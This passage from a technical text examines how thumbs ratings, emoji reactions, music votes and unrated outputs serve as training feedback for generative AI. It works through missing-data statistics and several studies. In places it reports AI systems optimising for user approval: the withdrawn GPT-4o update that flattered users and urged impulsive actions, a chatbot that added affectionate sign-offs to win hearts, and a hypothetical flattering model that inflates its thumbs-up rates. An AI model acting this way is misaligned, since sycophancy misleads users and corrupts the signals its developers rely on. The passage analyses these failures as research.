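Some of that lean may come from the feedback forms. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, studied feedback buttons and forms. The team inspected 40 products with generative features and found that 32 collected feedback on those features. Then 24 eBay employees assessed the feedback tools of 12 products, and 13 eBay users tried out a prototype.

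Almost all the tools asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or for details. Some products accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback on a phone, and a few offered no way to rate on a phone. Others hid the buttons until the user hovered over the output or held a finger on it. The number of thumbs-downs a company receives therefore depends partly on its product's layout. For example, phone users may seem more critical than web users only because the phone version has no thumbs-up button.

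The 13 users mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. A five-star scale required more precision than they could give, and one participant complained of "too many shades of gray". Everyone noticed thumbs placed below the output, but some overlooked thumbs placed on top of an image.

Participants who noticed the thumbs buttons still disagreed about what they were rating. Even when a feature produced a single item, some thought they were rating that item and others the feature as a whole. When a response combined generated text with recommended listings, some thought the thumbs applied only to the listings. If the company attributes all these votes to the text, training will penalise the text for a bad listing.

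Participants readily used thumbs to rate unhelpful or irrelevant answers. For harmful outputs or technical faults, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report the problem, for instance in a menu. Thumbs data may therefore include many unhelpful answers but too few harmful ones. Lists of preset reasons helped people be specific, although the eBay employees found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart and criticised a form that offered "Being lazy" without explaining it.

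Frik and colleagues recommend high-contrast thumbs directly below the output, a label that names what the user is rating, optional reasons with a text box, and a separate route for serious problems. Their testers and evaluators all came from eBay, and the researchers set out to find design faults, not to measure how common they were. The confusion about scope is still worth taking seriously, because it arose even in a supervised test, after the researchers had told people which feature they were using.

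### Consent, and the case of emoji reactions

Anyone who clicks a thumb knows they have sent a vote, but it is less clear what else they have sent. Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of who would see the feedback, whether it would train a model or what data would go with it. Those with a notice usually showed it in the form that opened after the click, and in some cases the vote had already been sent by then. Many testers expected the company to receive the output and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history.

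When a user clicks a thumb, the company has a natural moment to explain how it will use the feedback and ask for consent. Passive signals have no such moment, so consent has to come from a setting or from terms the user accepted earlier. Most testers in the eBay study found even a short, clear privacy notice unremarkable, and some admitted they wouldn't read it in real life. Users can also avoid giving ratings by ignoring the thumbs, but unless the product has an opt-out, they can withhold their reading time only by no longer using it.

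Emoji reactions fall between thumbs and passive signals. Researchers at Meta, who trained a chatbot to attract love reactions, call these reactions implicit feedback, although the user has to choose to add the heart. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use "implicit" similarly, for unrequested comments that users write to a chatbot about its answers. They contrast these with feedback that a product asks for, which can interrupt people.

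Many hearts count as explicit feedback if that means a deliberate judgement of an output. Their direction is clear, they attach to one message, and only people who choose to react supply them. But hearts in a messaging app are also social gestures. Users may add one to thank a friend, end a conversation politely or show affection for a character they enjoy talking to, and not all of these are opinions about how good the last message was. Users may also not know that a heart will become a training label, because it looks like part of the conversation, while a thumb under a chatbot's answer looks like a message to the company. It therefore makes sense for a trainer to treat a heart as explicit when deciding whether it is positive or negative, but as a passive signal, like listening time, when considering consent.

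### Thumbs and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case against explicit feedback's reputation as the trustworthy kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

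OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score from signal $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

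For example, suppose (with made-up numbers) that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the total 0.4 points toward the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to make flattery more probable. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed this.

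It is uncertain how much the thumbs contributed to the shift. The post does not report how the reward signals were weighted or give results for a version trained without the thumbs. It says only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's April post had said more briefly that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

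OpenAI says it usually judges A/B tests by thumbs, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Thumbs would have been a poor measure in that A/B test because the update had trained the model partly on them. A higher rate of thumbs-ups was likely whether or not the model had become better.

The passive signals did no better. The same tests included patterns of use, and OpenAI reports no warning from them. After release, user feedback helped expose the problem. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including that feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI doesn't separate thumbs from written complaints in its posts, but written complaints from people who had experienced the flattery may have been more informative than the vote totals.

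### A better assistant with lower ratings

The GPT-4o case has no control group for the thumbs ratings. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Microsoft Research in which ratings and quality moved in opposite directions.

In the study, 297 people recruited online each wrote two workplace briefs, one on whether a city should adopt a four-day week for its employees and the other on how a consulting client should introduce hybrid work. Everyone wrote with GPT-5.3 in a window that combined a chat with an editable document. For the first brief, 153 people also got planning panels. After an initial request, these asked who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then offered ways to divide up the task. The other 144 had no panels, and nobody had them for the second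 brief.

GPT-5.4 scored each brief on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument and the credibility of the evidence. The researchers had noticed that layout affected its scores, so they removed the formatting first. Human raters also scored a sample of the briefs with the original formatting.

| Outcome | Effect of the planning panels | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scored by GPT-5.4 (1 to 4) | +0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
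| Quality scored by human raters (52 briefs) | +0.44 | 0.16 to 0.72 |
| Helpfulness of the AI, rated by its user (1 to 5) | −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.17 |
| Sense of control, rated by the user (1 to 5) | −0.25 | −0.49 to −0.02 |
| Mental load, rated by the user (1 to 10) | +0.75 | 0.38 to 1.11 |

GPT-5.4's scores were 0.29 standard deviations higher for briefs written with the panels. If the scores follow a bell curve, a brief written with the panels would beat one written without them about 58% of the time. People who had used the panels still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the second brief, which they wrote without them. The gain was much larger in the human raters' scores. Layout may explain some of that difference, because the panel group's briefs had more headings and only the humans could see them as headings, but the humans found the largest gain in feasibility. Human and GPT-5.4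 scores agreed only moderately on individual briefs (a correlation of 0.66), and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

The lower helpfulness ratings may have accurately reflected that the assistant gave people more to do. People with the panels spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and found the work more demanding. Nobody wrote the same brief with and without the panels, so the people who had them couldn't know that their briefs had turned out better. The ratings also came from a survey question after the task, and thumbs on individual answers might have given different results. But a company that used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have dropped the panels. Training on the ratings would have discouraged the model from asking questions like those in the panels.

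Choosing the version with more time spent would have favored the one that produced better briefs, but apparently only by accident, because the panels took time to fill in. Once the researchers adjusted for the panels, people who took longer did not write better briefs, so there would have been little reason to reward time itself.

Two other studies suggest that the size of the problem depends on the task. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes an AI system that reviews scientific manuscripts, reports that reviews participants found more critical also got slightly lower helpfulness ratings (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings, and some harsh reviews may have been wrong. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised short texts with assistants that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their writing improved by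 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective assistant and by 0.24 with the most sycophantic one, but the study could detect no difference in the final texts after adjusting for first-draft quality and task. People exchanged about three messages per task whichever assistant they had, so message counts would not have shown which assistants were sycophantic. Flattery about a practice text probably does less harm than flattery about a decision to stop seeing a doctor, and a study of writing quality can't measure that second kind of harm.

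### Votes on music

Music makes the question harder because there is no agreed score to check votes against. The main published example is still the 2024 MusicRL experiment, in which users could award a trophy to one of two clips. Cideron and colleagues deliberately gave users no instructions because they wanted to capture overall taste rather than judgments of any particular attribute. Users had to listen to both clips, but the paper gives no minimum listening time, so a vote after two seconds of each might have counted as much as one after two full plays.

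The reward model fitted to these votes matched users' votes only 60% of the time. Cideron and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the votes reflected. Removing the text of the request from the reward model's input barely changed its accuracy. MuLan, a model that compares text with audio, scored the winning clip as the better match to the request 51.6% of the time, close to chance. An automatic estimate of sound quality picked the winner 53.3% of the time. Giving the reward model only three to five seconds of audio cut its accuracy to 56%. Sound quality is usually apparent within a few seconds, so the drop suggests that people were also responding to how the music developed.

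The votes therefore seem to carry information that the automatic scores lack, but they are a weak measure of whether the music matched the user's request. A company that used trophies as its only reward could end up with a generator that makes pleasant music and ignores requests. Cideron and colleagues saw signs of this. Training on the votes made the music match the request slightly less at first, and much less when they trained for too long.

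They also trained a second version of MusicLM on the two automatic scores, which rate sound quality and how well the music matches the request, and a third on those scores and then the votes. Listeners with at least six years' experience of varied music compared the versions on 101 requests, with three ratings for each comparison.

| Training reward | Wins against the original MusicLM, excluding ties | Average score (1 to 5) |
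|---|---|---|
| None (original MusicLM) | n/a | 3.07 |
| Users' votes | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic scores | 83% | 3.54 |
| Automatic scores, then votes | 87% | 3.82 |

The version trained on automatic scores did better against the original model than the version trained on votes, but listeners rated the two about equally when they compared them directly. The version trained on both beat the votes-only version 62% of the time and the scores-only version 66% of the time, which is the study's strongest evidence that the votes helped.

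The comparison slightly favours the automatic scores because the researchers told the listeners to consider the match with the request and the sound quality, which the automatic scores measure, as well as overall appeal. The voters had received no such instruction. The automatic scores also relied on explicit feedback, because the researchers had trained the sound-quality estimator on ratings from people who judged only how clips sounded. These narrow ratings from a few paid raters worked about as well as open-ended votes from a very large number of users.

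Nobody outside Google can reanalyse the votes. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a review of the field, describes them as private and as the largest known set of human preferences for generated music. The published account also omits how many users listened to both clips and gave neither a trophy, a number that would help in interpreting the votes.

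## What the absence of a rating can tell a trainer

A no-rating is an output that a product showed and a user could have rated but didn't. A user who plays two clips and gives neither a trophy may have liked both or disliked both, and the log is the same either way. Chatbots produce far more of these no-ratings.

A user who leaves no rating may have been satisfied and moved on. They may have been indifferent, or mildly displeased but not enough to click. They may not have read the answer, or not have seen the thumbs, which some products hide until the user hovers over the text. Or they may never rate anything. Satisfaction, indifference and mild displeasure are all opinions of the answer, but a user who didn't read it has no opinion for the trainer to recover. Users who never rate do form opinions, but these are never logged.

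However many ratings are missing, a trainer can't distinguish these cases without assuming something about how people decide whether to rate.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, and *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies the standard classes to ratings. Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance of a rating doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This would be the case if a product picked 2% of its answers at random, asked for a rating of each and always got one.

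Ratings are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on things the trainer can see. Suppose phone users rate less often than web users because the button is harder to find, but satisfied and dissatisfied people on the same device are equally likely to click it. The ratings then over-represent web users. The trainer knows which device each rating came from, so they can remove the distortion by analyzing each device separately.

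Ratings are "missing not at random" if a user's chance of leaving one depends on the opinion it would have recorded. If annoyed users rate more readily than satisfied ones, the people who rate differ from those who don't in their satisfaction, which is what the trainer wants to measure. Grouping users by device won't correct for this difference.

When ratings are missing at random, the likelihood (the probability a model gives the data) splits into one factor for the ratings and another for the pattern of gaps, so the trainer can drop the second factor and fit the model to the ratings alone without bias. When ratings are missing not at random, the likelihood doesn't split this way, and fitting the ratings alone gives biased results.

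### How little silence changes the odds

Some invented rates show the size of the problem. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are good, that 2% of the good ones get a thumbs-up and that 5% of the bad ones get a thumbs-down. To keep things simple, nobody clicks the wrong thumb. Out of 10,000 answers:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Thumbs-down | 0 | 100 | 100 |
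| No rating | 7,840 | 1,900 | 9,740 |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 260 ratings, 61.5% are positive, which makes the chatbot look much worse than it is. Of the 9,740 unrated answers, 80.5% are good. Learning that an answer got no rating therefore raises the probability that it is good from 80% to 80.5%.

Let $g$ be the share of good answers, $a$ the chance that a good one gets a thumbs-up and $b$ the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-down. Silence changes the odds that an answer is good to

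$$\frac{g}{1-g} \times \frac{1-a}{1-b} = 4 \times \frac{0.98}{0.95} \approx 4.13.$$

When people rarely rate either good or bad answers, the second fraction is close to 1 and a missing rating provides almost no information about the answer. It provides more when the user rates often. For a user who gives a thumbs-down to half of all bad answers and a thumbs-up to a tenth of good ones, the fraction is 0.9/0.5, and a missing rating raises the probability that the answer was good from 80% to about 88%. A company could estimate such rates for its most frequent raters, but not for the large majority of users, who have never rated an answer.

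The trainer also doesn't know the 80%. The log contains only the counts in the last column, which give $g \times a = 1.6\%$ and $(1-g) \times b = 1.0\%$. These are two equations with three unknowns, so very different values of $g$, $a$ and $b$ fit the same log.

| Share of answers that are good | Good answers that get a thumbs-up | Bad answers that get a thumbs-down | Share of unrated answers that are good |
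|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 1.25% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 49.7% |
| 61.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 80.5% |
| 95% | 1.7% | 20% | 95.9% |

Any share of good answers from 1.6% to 99% would fit the log. Ten times as much traffic would multiply every count by ten and rule out none of these rows. If ratings are missing completely at random, the row with 61.5% is correct, but nothing in the log shows that it is.

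### What Yahoo's radio listeners left unrated

Finding out which row is true requires opinions that people didn't volunteer. Marlin's team collected some from users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service where listeners could rate the current song from one to five stars to influence what their station played. In August and September 2006, 35,786 users followed a link in the player to the study's website. Most of the published results cover 5,400 of these users, all of whom had already rated at least ten songs.

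The researchers first asked how people decide what to rate. About 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For songs they loved, 94% said they rated them "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. By their own account, then, these listeners were most likely to leave a song unrated when they felt neutral about it.

Each participant then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer in this survey than among the songs the same people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both by choice and in the survey, and the two ratings agreed well. The gap therefore came mainly from which songs people had chosen to rate, not from harsher rating in the survey.

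Marlin and colleagues also compared the two sets of ratings to estimate how likely users were to rate a song, depending on their opinion of it. A song that a user would give one star had a 1.4% chance of being rated in ordinary use. The chance was 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. Users were therefore about 16 times as likely to rate a five-star song as a one-star song.

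This can be consistent with the survey, in which people claimed to rate hated songs more often than neutral ones. The survey covered songs that people had heard, while the estimated propensities cover all 1,000 songs, including those a user's station never played, and over time the station played fewer songs the user disliked. The 1.4% therefore reflects both how rarely users heard a song they disliked and how rarely they rated it when they did. A chatbot's user sees every answer they ask for, so a trainer shouldn't apply the LaunchCast figures to thumbs ratings, where complaints may well outnumber praise.

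The bias had a large effect on predictions. The researchers took a model that sorts users into groups with similar tastes, trained it on about 218,000 ratings that people had chosen to give, and tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. At best, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. With more groups, the model fitted the training ratings better but predicted ratings of the random songs slightly worse. When the researchers added the five propensities, estimated from 400 people outside the test, the error fell to 0.71 stars.

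They also let the model learn the propensities during training, starting from the good estimates. This version still beat the model that ignored the blanks, but did not come close to 0.71. Its estimates tended to imply that almost every missing rating would have been two stars. As with the many matching rows, too many explanations fit the log, and the fitting procedure picks one for reasons unrelated to what listeners think. A few thousand ratings of random songs were enough to solve this problem, while more than 200,000 volunteered ratings were not. However, the study provides little evidence about people who never rate songs, since its main participants had all rated at least ten.

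### Five ways to treat the blanks

Trainers have five main ways to handle unrated answers. The last column gives each method's estimate of the share of good answers in the invented example, where the true share is 80%.

| Treatment | Role of an unrated answer | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop unrated answers | None | Satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate | 61.5% |
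| Count them as negatives | A bad answer | Every good answer gets a thumbs-up | 1.6% |
| Learn from positive and unlabelled data | Partly good, partly bad | All good answers have the same chance of a thumbs-up, which the trainer can estimate | 80% |
| Weight ratings by inverse propensity | Similar rated answers stand in for it | The trainer knows each answer's chance of a rating, and none is zero | 80% |
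| Ask a random sample | The user's reply replaces the blank | The people asked do reply, and mean what they say | 80%, within sampling error |

### Dropping the unrated answers

Most training methods drop unrated answers by default because their loss functions can't use them. Direct preference optimisation needs two answers to the same request and a choice between them, so it can't learn even from a lone thumbs-up. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable.

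Let $r_\theta(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, the log ratio that the drift penalty averages, and let $z_0$ be a reference point, which in theory equals that average. The loss for one answer is

$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

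Training makes desirable answers more probable relative to the reference point and undesirable ones less probable. The curve $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, so an answer has little influence if the model's current probabilities strongly contradict its label. This limits the harm from mistaken thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, but correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn from can also have too little effect.

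KTO works without pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model, on a public set of conversations, keeping only one answer per request, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model's answers beat the dataset's reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained on all the pairs with direct preference optimisation. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so it is safest to conclude only that KTO did no worse with much less data.

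In another test, the researchers discarded a random 90% of the desirable answers and raised the weight $\lambda_D$ on the rest. KTO still outperformed direct preference optimisation. That is encouraging for a product with few thumbs-ups, but because the selection was random, the remaining answers were typical of all the desirable ones. The good answers that real users choose to praise may not be typical.

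The loss has two cases, desirable and undesirable, and an unrated answer fits neither. To use the 9,740 unrated answers, a trainer would first have to label them as one or the other. Labeling them undesirable would make about 80% of all the undesirable labels wrong, far more than the flat ends of the curve could offset. The weights don't solve this either. The researchers recommend setting them so that desirable examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, a range they chose because it did well on benchmarks, whereas good answers in the invented example outnumber bad ones four to one.

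### Counting silence as zero

Counting silence as zero is common for signal models because it turns every answer into a training example. Let $x$ stand for an answer together with its request, let $y = 1$ if the answer is good, and let $s = 1$ if it gets a thumbs-up. If only good answers get one, the model learns

$$p(s=1 \mid x) = p(y=1 \mid x)\; p(s=1 \mid y=1,\, x),$$

the probability that the answer is good times the probability that someone reacts to a good answer of this kind. Suppose unit conversions are always right but get a thumbs-up only 0.5% of the time, while letters of condolence are good 60% of the time and get a thumbs-up from 5% of the users they please. The model should score the conversions at 0.5% and the letters at 3%. Both scores are correct predictions of a click. Anyone who reads them as quality will conclude that the letters are six times better.

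Rare reactions also make a model's scores hard to interpret. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% of the training data so that their model had enough of them to learn from. A model trained this way predicts how often people react in the altered data, which is much higher than the real rate. The trainer can convert its scores to real rates if the messages with hearts and the messages without were each sampled at random.

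Raising the share of positives multiplies the odds of a reaction by the same factor for every message:

$$k = \frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999} = 111.$$

Dividing the odds by $k$ undoes this. A score $q$ corresponds to a true probability of

$$p = \frac{q}{q + 111\,(1-q)}.$$

A score of 0.1 means a probability of 0.1%, which is the probability for an average message. A score of 0.5 means about 0.9%, and a score of 0.9 means 7.5%.

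The conversion leaves the ranking of individual messages unchanged, but it can change the ranking of averages. If one chatbot's messages all score 0.5, and another's score 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half, their average scores are equal. After conversion, the first should get hearts on 0.9% of its messages and the second on 3.8%. The converted score still only predicts hearts, so it doesn't account for people who liked a message but didn't give it one.

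### Learning from positives and unlabelled answers

Biologists have a similar problem with databases. A database of proteins that carry signals across cell membranes has no matching list of proteins that don't, and a protein may be missing only because no one has added it yet. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to learn from such data if every positive example has the same chance $c$ of being labeled. For thumbs-up ratings, this assumption means that all good answers are equally likely to get one, whatever their topic.

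The second factor in the formula for $p(s=1 \mid x)$ is then the constant $c$, and dividing by it gives

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{c}.$$

So the trainer can count a missing rating as zero, fit an ordinary signal model and divide its scores by $c$. If $c$ is 2%, an answer with a 1.5% chance of a thumbs-up has a 75% chance of being good. A trainer who only wants to rank answers doesn't need $c$, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order.

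The same result gives each unlabelled answer a pair of weights. It enters the training set twice, once as a good answer with weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{p(s=1 \mid x)}{1 - p(s=1 \mid x)}$$

and once as a bad answer with weight $1 - w(x)$. With the invented rates and no information about the individual answer, $w$ is 0.797. This is slightly below 80% because the method uses only thumbs-ups and leaves the 100 thumbs-downs among the unlabelled answers.

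Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the model's scores over the labelled examples. In a test on artificial data where the true value was 0.2, the estimate from 20 labelled examples was 0.193. But their proof assumes that each labelled example's features guarantee it is positive, so the method needs a model that can separate good answers from bad ones. A signal model that can't separate them at all will give every answer the overall thumbs-up rate of 1.6%. The average over praised answers, and therefore the estimate of $c$, will also be 1.6%. Dividing each score by $c$ then gives every answer a 100% probability of being good.

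The assumption that $c$ is constant is the larger worry for user feedback. Suppose $c$ averages 2%, but good replies to someone in mourning get a thumbs-up 6% of the time and correct unit conversions 0.5%. Dividing these rates by 2% gives a correct conversion a 25% chance of being good and a good condolence a 300% chance. The trainer can tell from the 300% that the assumption has failed, but the 25% looks reasonable. The ranking is also wrong, because equally good answers get very different scores.

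Later work tries to relax the assumption. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods either estimate a separate propensity for each example or accept very restrictive assumptions about which examples get labels. The paper proposes a more general assumption. Some assumption is always necessary, because without one the log fits more than one answer.

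### Giving rare ratings more weight

A trainer who knows how likely each answer was to get a rating can use the rated answers to represent the unrated ones. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, took this idea from survey sampling and medical statistics. A rated answer that had a 2% chance of being rated counts 50 times, because it represents 50 similar answers. In the invented example, the 160 thumbs-ups count 50 times each and the 100 thumbs-downs 20 times each. This gives the correct totals of 8,000 good answers and 2,000 bad ones.

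The derivation is short. Let $\delta_i$ be whatever the trainer wants to average over all $N$ answers, such as a reward model's error on answer $i$. Let $O_i$ be 1 if that answer has a rating and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be its propensity, the probability that $O_i = 1$. The estimate uses only the rated answers:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{O_i\, \delta_i}{p_i}.$$

The average value of $O_i$ is $p_i$, so it cancels the $p_i$ underneath:

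$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i\, \delta_i}{p_i} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i.$$

On average, the estimate equals what the trainer would have got if everyone had rated everything.

Schnabel and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a table of film ratings that they had filled in completely, so they knew every rating. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones, to imitate people who rate what they like. They then compared two sets of predictions, one that mistook some one-star films for five-star films and another that mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Counting only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second. The first set was worse but looked nearly perfect because few of the ratings it got wrong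 had been revealed. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

With real ratings, the weights reduced a standard recommender's average error more for songs than for coats. The error fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81 on random songs from the Yahoo study, and from 0.92 to 0.86 in a simulated shop where 290 people rated coats.

The weights make the estimate noisier. In the example, each of the 160 thumbs-ups has a weight of 50, so chance variation in their number gives the estimated share of good answers a standard error of about six percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ reduces the standard error to about two points but adds a small bias.

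Every propensity must also be above zero. A user who never rates has a propensity of zero, and weighting other people's votes can't reveal what that user thinks. The weighted result describes people who sometimes rate, and applying it to people who never do assumes that they hold similar opinions.

The main difficulty is finding the propensities. If the trainer believed that bad answers got a thumbs-down 2.5% of the time instead of 5%, the 100 thumbs-downs would stand for 4,000 bad answers. The total would come to 12,000 answers when there were only 10,000, which would reveal the mistake. But every row of the earlier table adds up to 10,000, so this check can't tell those rows apart. For the Yahoo songs, Schnabel's team calculated propensities with Bayes' rule:

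$$p(\text{rated} \mid \text{opinion}) = \frac{p(\text{opinion} \mid \text{rated})\; p(\text{rated})}{p(\text{opinion})}.$$

Both terms in the numerator come from the log. The denominator is how common each opinion is among all songs, rated or not, which the researchers estimated from 5% of the random ratings. For the coats, they predicted who would rate what from features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour. This method needs no random sample, but it assumes that those features account for which coats each shopper rates, which amounts to assuming that the ratings are missing at random.

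### Asking people who stayed silent

A trainer who only wants to know the share of good answers can use the random sample alone, because it gives the share directly. Weighting helps later, when the trainer wants to fit a reward model to the much larger log of volunteered ratings.

The sample doesn't need to be large. If a company picks 1,000 answers at random and every user replies, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Missing replies cause the same problem as missing ratings, on a smaller scale. If 900 people reply and 80% of them are satisfied, the share among all 1,000 is between 72% and 82%, whatever the other 100 think. With only 300 replies, the range is 24% to 94%, which is still narrower than the 1.6% to 99% range from the log.

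The company also has to decide whether to randomly sample answers or users. Sampling answers gives the most weight to heavy users, while sampling users weights everyone equally. Both methods measure what people think of an answer, which can differ from its quality as much as any other rating can.

### When a robot's teacher declines to choose

People can also decline a direct request for a judgement, as when neither of two options is worth choosing. Robotics researchers have built this into simulations. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested methods that train simulated robots on preferences between pairs of short movements. A program plays the human teacher and knows the true reward for each movement. In one of its settings, it skips a query, meaning that it gives no preference, whenever the better of the two movements falls below a threshold:

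$$\max\left(\sum_t r_t^{0},\ \sum_t r_t^{1}\right) < \delta_{\text{skip}},$$

where $r_t^0$ and $r_t^1$ are the rewards of the two movements at time $t$. This silence is missing not at random by construction, since it happens only when both movements are poor.

Lee and colleagues found that the methods coped fairly well with a teacher that skipped poor pairs. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the methods did better with this teacher than with one that answered every query correctly. Wrong answers were far more damaging, and performance often dropped when the teacher made mistakes in 10% of cases. Skipping probably does little harm because the training uses only differences within a pair. The teacher skips pairs based on how good they are, but the preferences it does give are still correct.

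A method that learns from separate good and bad labels would be harmed more, because poor movements would disappear from its data. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use labels of this kind and include skipping among their simulated human errors, but they changed the rule so that a skip removes a label with a fixed probability of 10% or 25%, however good the movement was. Each label gets only one of five types of error, so skipping removes only about 2% or 5% of all labels. They state the change openly, and it makes sense for labels collected in advance, but their results can't show how well the method would work with users who stay silent specifically about bad movements.

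A music generator that offers two clips is closer to the B-Pref case. If users withhold the trophy when both clips are poor, the model can still learn from the remaining votes which of two clips people prefer, but not that some requests produce only poor clips.

### Comparing two versions

Silence is much more useful for comparing versions of a product. An A/B test gives both versions about the same mix of people who never rate, people who miss the button and people who complain about everything. If a good answer has the same chance $a$ of a thumbs-up in both versions, the ratio of their thumbs-up rates is

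$$\frac{g_B \times a}{g_A \times a} = \frac{g_B}{g_A}.$$

The unknown propensity cancels out, so the company learns which version gives more good answers without knowing how many either gives. The company needs the unrated answers to calculate the denominator of each rate.

With the invented rates, raising the share of good answers from 80% to 85% would lift thumbs-ups from 1.60% to 1.70% of answers and cut thumbs-downs from 1.00% to 0.75%. By the usual standard, detecting the rise in thumbs-ups would take about 250,000 answers per version, and more if each user contributes many answers. The fall in thumbs-downs is proportionally larger, so about 22,000 would be enough to detect it.

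The comparison fails if a version changes people's readiness to rate. Random assignment makes the users alike, but one model might still ask for a thumbs-up at the end of every answer. If that raised $a$ from 2% to 2.5%, thumbs-ups would rise by a quarter with no change in quality. A model can also encourage ratings more subtly. People often add a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and Han and colleagues report that training Meta's chatbot heavily on hearts produced needless closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

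Comparing thumbs-ups with thumbs-downs catches some of these cases. If people rate more often, both should rise, whereas better answers should raise thumbs-ups and lower thumbs-downs. A flattering model could still pass this check. Suppose it gives no more good answers than before, but pleased users become slightly more likely to praise it (2.125% instead of 2%) and annoyed users less likely to complain (3.75% instead of 5%). Thumbs-ups then come to 1.70% and thumbs-downs to 0.75%, the same figures as for the version that had improved. To tell the two apart, the company would have to survey a random sample of each version's users or check the answers directly.

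## Retries, corrections and accepted suggestions as feedback

People who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down still react to outputs by rephrasing a request, correcting a mistake, accepting a line of code or pressing the button for another song. A trainer can usually learn more from these acts than from time spent, because each one responds to a particular output. If someone asks a chatbot how many grams are in an ounce and then writes "I meant a troy ounce", the trainer learns that the answer was unsuitable and what the user wanted instead.

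How much a retry reveals depends on what the user changes. Someone who asks a music generator for another clip with the same request may dislike the first clip or may just want a choice, but someone who first adds "slower, no drums" has stated what was wrong. A company that measures engagement by the number of requests and uses it as the reward would count both retries as successes.

### Five kinds of next message

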